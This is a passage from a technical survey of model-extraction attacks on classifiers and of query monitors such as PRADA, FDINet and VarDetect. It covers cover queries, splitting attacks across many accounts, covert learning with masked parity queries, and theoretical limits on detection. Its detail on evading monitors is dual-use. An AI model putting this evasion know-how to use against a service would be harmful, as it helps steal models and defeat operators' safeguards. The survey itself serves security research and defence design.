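With separate histories, no account sent enough queries for PRADA to start its statistical test. Lowering the minimum wouldn't help much, because PRADA can't tell from a handful of distances whether they follow a bell curve. The shared history restored detection, and improved on the single-account result, until the attacker added cover queries.

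Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that mixing in ordinary traffic makes the shared monitor useless in practice, because 99 out of 100 alarms were false. But PRADA seems to have flagged almost every query. Attack queries were 1% of the mixed traffic, so a monitor that flagged everything would have caught the whole attack, though only 1% of its alarms would have been correct. The cover traffic hid which queries belonged to the attack, but not that an attack was under way.

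In their procedure, the attacker's own accounts also send the ordinary queries, so many of the "false" alarms would have been for accounts that deserved blocking. But a real service would also have honest customers' queries in the same history, and a monitor that flags everything during an attack would flag those too.

Kesarwani and colleagues had already measured how much accounts could learn together. Ten users attacked the tree for the happiness survey at the same time, each with path-finding. After 1,000 queries from each, the box score was 28% for one user, 51% for three together and 69% for five. The combined score grew more slowly than the number of users because the users explored some of the same leaves. A group that divided up the work would presumably overlap less.

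### Finding the accounts that belong together

A service that wants to use joint scores must decide which accounts to combine. Among 1,000 customers there are more than eight trillion groups of five, too many to check. Kesarwani and colleagues use a greedy search, which starts with the customer who has learned the most and repeatedly adds whoever raises the joint score most until the group is complete. This takes about 5,000 checks.

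The search finds a group that could rebuild much of the tree together, but its members may not be working together. Five large honest customers might also have a high joint score. If an attacker spreads the queries across enough accounts, each account adds so little that the search may pick large customers first.

*FDINet* looks for accounts that behave alike. For each pair of suspicious accounts, it runs a statistical test on the distances between their queries and the selected training images. If the test finds no significant difference, it treats the accounts as working together. In a simulation with 100 accounts, of which 2 to 20 were working together on the same attack, its accuracy was above 91%.

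But each account in that simulation sent 50,000 queries. With only a few queries per account, the test would rarely find a significant difference between any two accounts and would classify nearly all of them as partners. Honest customers' queries also resemble one another, so the monitor excludes accounts that pass its ordinary check from the collusion test. Cover queries that get an account through the ordinary check therefore protect it from both. The test also had trouble separating two attacks that drew on the same collection of public photographs, so it could wrongly link two independent attackers.

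A monitor that pools all traffic doesn't have to work out which accounts are partners. The 2026 language-model detector can work this way, since it needs only a batch of queries, not the accounts behind them. But in a pooled batch, honest customers' queries act as cover for the attack. If a service receives a million queries a day and 10,000 of them come from an attack, the attack makes up 1% of the traffic, well below the 5% at which the detector already missed two batches in five. An alarm on a pooled batch also doesn't identify the accounts responsible, so the service would still have to find them.

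### What a shared history reveals

A query history shared across customers can reveal one customer's queries to another. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), using a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. Creating one often takes many similar queries, so the defence stores a fingerprint of every query from every customer and rejects any new query that is too similar to an earlier one.

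Anyone can use this to find out whether a certain input has been sent before, by sending it and seeing whether the service rejects it. Debenedetti and colleagues tried this with 1,000 images that simulated customers had sent and 1,000 that nobody had, and identified all 2,000 correctly. The same trick could reveal whether a person whose details the attacker knows had asked a lender for a loan. Storing fingerprints instead of the queries didn't prevent the leak, because the attacker learns from the service's reaction and doesn't need access to the stored data.

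They didn't run the attack on a monitor for model extraction, although they name such monitors among the filters that can create the problem. The leak would probably be weaker for a monitor that reacts to an average over many queries, since one customer's query hardly changes the average. It could still be serious in a small decision-tree leaf. If a shared margin monitor has counted only a few queries in that leaf, and an attacker has brought the overall ratio to just below the threshold, a single earlier customer's query could determine whether the next one sets off the alarm.

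A service can reduce the leak by alerting its staff instead of reacting at once, as Pal and colleagues intended for VarDetect. But the attacker can then continue until someone checks the alert, and an attack that needs only a few hundred queries may finish first.

### Making extra accounts less useful

Diao and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't need a shared history or a decision about who is attacking. It applies to models that generate text or images, which use random numbers to vary their answers. In the simplest version, the service uses one set of random numbers for every account's first request, another set for every account's second request, and so on. Each customer still gets answers as varied as before, but an attacker who sends the same requests from 50 accounts gets 50 copies of the same answers. Because customers ask different things, the full version does this separately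 for each group of requests with similar meanings.

Suppose an attacker has $K$ accounts and sends $T$ requests from each. Normally, the gap between a surrogate's performance on the collected answers and on new ones shrinks as $1/\sqrt{KT}$. For the simplest version of the defence, Diao and colleagues prove a bound on this gap that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. With 100 accounts, the bound is ten times as large as without the defence, and opening more accounts doesn't lower it. They also report that the defence made copies worse in experiments on image generation, mathematics and programming.

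The random numbers depend only on the customer's own requests, so customers can't use the defence to discover what others have asked. But the defence doesn't apply to the classifiers in the earlier attacks. A decision tree or an SVM always gives the same answer to the same input, so there are no random numbers to share. An attacker who splits a path-finding attack across 50 accounts still gets a useful answer to every query.

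## What theory says about detecting extraction from queries

Attackers can defeat most of the monitors described so far by adding queries or accounts, but that may only mean that these monitors were too weak. In 2023, Ari Karchmer proved that for one large family of classifiers, no efficient monitor that relies only on queries can stop every extraction attack without interfering with honest customers. The proof assumes that a certain problem from cryptography is as hard as it appears to be.

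### Completeness and soundness

Karchmer requires a monitor to be complete, meaning that honest customers can use the service freely, and sound, meaning that it catches attackers and prevents them from rebuilding the model. A monitor could meet the first requirement alone by blocking nobody, or the second alone by blocking everyone.

A monitor that met both requirements would force attackers to query like honest customers. If honest queries are random draws from some distribution, an attacker would then have to learn the model from random examples. If that is hard, the monitor could in principle make the model provably secure.

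A linear classifier isn't hard to learn from random examples, so even a perfect monitor could only make extraction more expensive. Learning one takes roughly $d/\varepsilon$ random examples. Ignoring constant factors, copying the digit classifier as precisely as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did would take about 640,000 queries and cost about 64 dollars instead of 9 cents.

Decision trees look more promising for the defender. No known algorithm can efficiently learn every small tree from uniformly random examples, although a learner that can choose its queries can do so. Karchmer's theorem concerns this case.

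### Learning parity with noise

The theorem rests on an assumption about parity functions. A parity function has a hidden subset of $n$ binary features and returns 1 if an odd number of the features in that subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the subset from random inputs and their answers when a certain share of the answers, such as 10%, are wrong.

Without the wrong answers this would be easy, because each example is a linear equation and slightly more than $n$ of them are usually enough. But solving the equations means adding them together, and the errors accumulate until the result is useless. According to the lecture notes *Privacy* (Ozer and Yun, 2026), the best known algorithm takes time that grows as $2^{n/\log n}$. The theorem assumes the problem is hard even for algorithms that run for subexponential time, roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$. With 10,000 features, $2^{\sqrt n}$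 is $2^{100}$ steps, while the best known algorithm would take about $2^{750}$, again ignoring constants. Nobody has proved that a much faster algorithm doesn't exist.

The problem is easy if the attacker can choose the queries. The attacker sends a random input, then sends it again with one feature flipped. Apart from errors, the answers differ only if that feature is in the hidden subset. The attacker can find the whole subset by repeating this with a few random inputs per feature and taking a majority vote for each feature. The number of queries needed grows only slightly faster than $n$. However, a monitor could easily spot so many pairs of inputs that differ in a single feature.

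### Hiding a question in a random-looking query

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, found a way to ask such questions without sending recognisable pairs. Suppose the hidden subset consists of features 1 and 3 out of four, and the attacker wants to know whether feature 1 is in it. The input 1000 would answer this directly. Instead, the attacker adds 1000 to two random inputs, feature by feature, with 1 + 1 counting as 0:

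| Input | Sent to the service? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 (random) | yes | 1 |
| 1101 (random) | yes | 1 |
| 1000 (the real question) | no | wanted |
| 0011 (sum of all three) | yes | 1 |

The answer to a sum of inputs is the sum of their answers. The attacker therefore adds the two known answers to the last one, and 1 + 1 + 1 gives 1, so feature 1 is in the subset. An observer who doesn't know which random inputs went into the sum can't do this.

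In the full method, the attacker sends $n$ random inputs, adds up a secretly chosen subset of them, and flips a few features of the result at random. An observer might otherwise identify the subset by solving linear equations. Because of the flips, telling the masked query from a random input amounts to solving the parity problem with noise.

The flips sometimes make the answer wrong. For noisy parity functions, Canetti and Karchmer prove that the unmasked answer is correct more than 50.1% of the time, so the attacker repeats each question with new masks and takes a majority vote. If the rate were exactly 50.1%, the majority vote would need about a million repetitions to be right 98% of the time.

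A decision tree isn't a parity function, but a weighted sum of parity functions can represent it. Take a tree that grants a loan only if two yes/no features are both 1, and write "grant" as 1 and "refuse" as −1. Its output is

$$f(x) = -\tfrac12 - \tfrac12(-1)^{x_1} - \tfrac12(-1)^{x_2} + \tfrac12(-1)^{x_1+x_2}.$$

Canetti and Karchmer use masked queries to find the parity functions over a few features that have noticeable weights. They then estimate the weights from random examples and return the sign of the weighted sum. The result only approximates the target and isn't a tree, and its error is measured on uniformly random inputs.

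The definition of covert learning requires that a program with only random examples can produce a record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the learner's real one. For decision trees, this holds even if the observer chose the target function, so knowing its own tree doesn't help a service recognise the attack.

### No efficient monitor meets both requirements

Karchmer's theorem applies this to monitors. It covers classifiers that can be computed by a decision tree whose number of leaves grows at most polynomially with the number of features. If the assumption about noisy parities holds, no efficient monitor for such a classifier can be sound and also satisfy a basic form of completeness. A monitor that accepts random queries must also accept masked ones, because it can't distinguish between them.

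Cover queries are a much weaker disguise than covert learning. Even when 40 of them accompany each path-finding query, the attack queries still lie close to the boundary, so a monitor that examined the right feature of the traffic could pick them out. Larger batches also help a monitor detect attack queries diluted by cover queries, as the tests of the language-model detector showed. With covert learning, every query looks random, including those whose answers the attacker uses, so an efficient monitor gains nothing by waiting for more of them. The attacker can also choose all the queries in advance, whereas each query in a line search depends on the previous answer.

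Masked queries would also make the information-gain monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues less reliable. That monitor estimates how much a customer has learned by training a decision tree on the customer's query record. Only the attacker knows the masks, so the attacker can learn far more from the record than the tree captures. The monitor could therefore report a low extraction status for someone who already has a good copy of the classifier.

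### Honest customers who don't send random bits

The result for trees assumes that each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Few services have customers whose features follow this distribution. If 3% of loan applicants have been bankrupt, about half of the masked queries would describe a bankrupt applicant. A monitor that compares queries with ordinary traffic, such as VarDetect, could flag this difference without solving any hard problem.

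Karchmer extended the method to a class of distributions in which the features are still independent but don't have to be 0 and 1 with equal probability. This extension works only for classifiers that depend on about the logarithm of the total number of features, or around ten out of 1,000. Independence is also unrealistic, since an applicant's income, debt and age usually vary together. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a monitor could protect a tree whose honest inputs follow a complicated distribution that the attacker can't imitate.

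Numerical features aren't an obstacle in themselves, because a service could write an income as a string of bits and turn a test such as "income above 5.3" into a short chain of tests on those bits. But uniformly random bits would mean that incomes are spread evenly over the whole range and unrelated to debt. For the tabular data on which Quiring and colleagues tested their monitor, the theorem shows what no one can guarantee in general but doesn't provide a usable attack.

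Copying the trees in that experiment may not require such an elaborate attack. The theorem matters for trees that are hard to learn from random examples, but a service's tree has usually been trained on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Training a surrogate on similar inputs may be enough to get an approximate copy.

### Polynomial doesn't mean affordable

The number of queries that covert learning needs is polynomial in the number of features, but it is still very large. In the algorithm for trees, it grows with nearly the sixth power of the number of features and with the square of the number of leaves. For a tree with 20 yes/no features, ten leaves and a permitted error of 10%, the formula gives several hundred trillion queries before constant factors. Such a tree has only about a million possible inputs, so querying all of them would take far fewer queries.

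A limit on the number of queries, or a high enough price, can therefore stop this attack even though no monitor can recognise it. The theorem doesn't rule out such limits because they don't depend on telling attackers from customers, but a limit that honest customers regularly reach violates completeness.

An attacker who receives $q$ two-class labels can end up with one of at most $2^q$ different copies. For the digit classifier, covering every possible direction of the weight vector to within $10^{-4}$ takes about $2^{841}$ copies, so no method can guarantee that precision with fewer than about 841 labels, however it hides its queries. The attack by Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 900, which is close to the minimum. A limit of 800 queries per customer would rule out a copy with that guarantee, but it would also stop an honest customer after 800 digits.

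The defence in *QUEEN* (2024) limits the number of honest answers only for queries in a region it treats as sensitive, so customers whose queries fall elsewhere are unaffected. It relates this limit to the error of the best copy an attacker can train. Masking wouldn't help the attacker here, because a masked query in the sensitive region still counts towards the limit.

An attacker can weaken any per-account limit by using several accounts, and theory suggests that this can also make extraction hard to detect. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) divides the queries among $k$ servers so that the queries sent to any $k-1$ of them together reveal no more than random examples would. The method works for functions that are sums of a few parity functions, including shallow decision trees, again on uniformly random inputs, and it doesn't need the assumption about noisy parities.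 If accounts with separate histories take the place of servers, a service that fails to link even one of the $k$ accounts to the others would have nothing to detect in the rest.

For adversarial examples, Hooda and colleagues derive less absolute limits in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, which gives upper bounds on how many attacks a monitor can detect at a given false-alarm rate. Similar bounds for extraction would be more useful to an operator than a theorem about all polynomial-size trees, since an operator can tolerate some missed attacks and some false alarms.

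### Hiding the result of a line search

In *Private Sequential Learning*, Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu (2018) study a much simpler case, in which an observer watches a single line search. The observer knows the searcher's method and every query, but not the answers. For example, a company that surveys consumers to find the best price may want to hide that price from a competitor who takes part in the survey.

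Ordinary binary search reveals where the boundary is, because the last query is always next to it. Querying a fixed grid reveals nothing about the boundary's location, but it takes 799 queries instead of 10 in the loan example, where incomes range from 0 to 8 and the precision is 0.01.

A compromise is to run several searches at once. Suppose the searcher wants the observer to have at most a one-in-four chance of guessing the cut to within 1. Three queries, at 2, 4 and 6, divide the range into quarters. The searcher then repeatedly halves the quarter that contains the cut, and makes a matching query at the same position in each of the other three. Each search takes eight queries, so the total is $3 + 4 \times 8 = 35$, and the observer is left with four equally likely locations for the cut.

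Tsitsiklis and colleagues show that far fewer queries are enough under their definition of privacy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the searcher's precision as a share of the range, and $1/L$ the observer's permitted chance of success. If the observer's guess may be off by as much as the theorem allows, the minimum number of queries $N$ for $L \ge 3$ satisfies

$$\log_2\frac{1}{L\varepsilon} + 2L - 4 \;\le\; N \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{L\varepsilon} + 2L .$$

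With $\varepsilon = 1/800$ and $L = 4$, the logarithm rounds up to 8, so the minimum lies between 12 and 16 queries.

The 16-query method begins with four pairs of queries, with the two queries in each pair 0.01 apart. If the cut lies inside a pair, the searcher has found it and runs a fake search elsewhere. Otherwise, the searcher runs a real search. The observer can't rule out any of the pairs, which satisfies the definition. But if every position of the cut is equally likely, it lies inside a pair only 0.5% of the time, so an observer who assumes the search is real will nearly always be right. Tsitsiklis and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

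Requiring privacy on average over all positions removes it, but makes the number of queries roughly proportional to $L$ when the searcher wants high precision. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (Xu, Xu and Yang, 2019) shows that the searcher can save queries by narrowing the range openly at first and adding decoys only later. For example, if the observer must guess to within 0.05 instead of 1, the loan searcher can openly reduce the range to a width of 0.5 with four queries, divide it into quarters with three more, and run a four-query search in each quarter, for a total of 23 queries instead of 35.

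These methods hide the value that a search finds, but not the search itself. Hiding the value doesn't help against the service that owns the classifier, which already knows where the cut is and which answers it gave. The decoys would still dilute a margin monitor's count, as cover queries do, with only six of the 35 queries within 0.1 of the cut at 5.3. But a test for line searches would find four searches instead of one.
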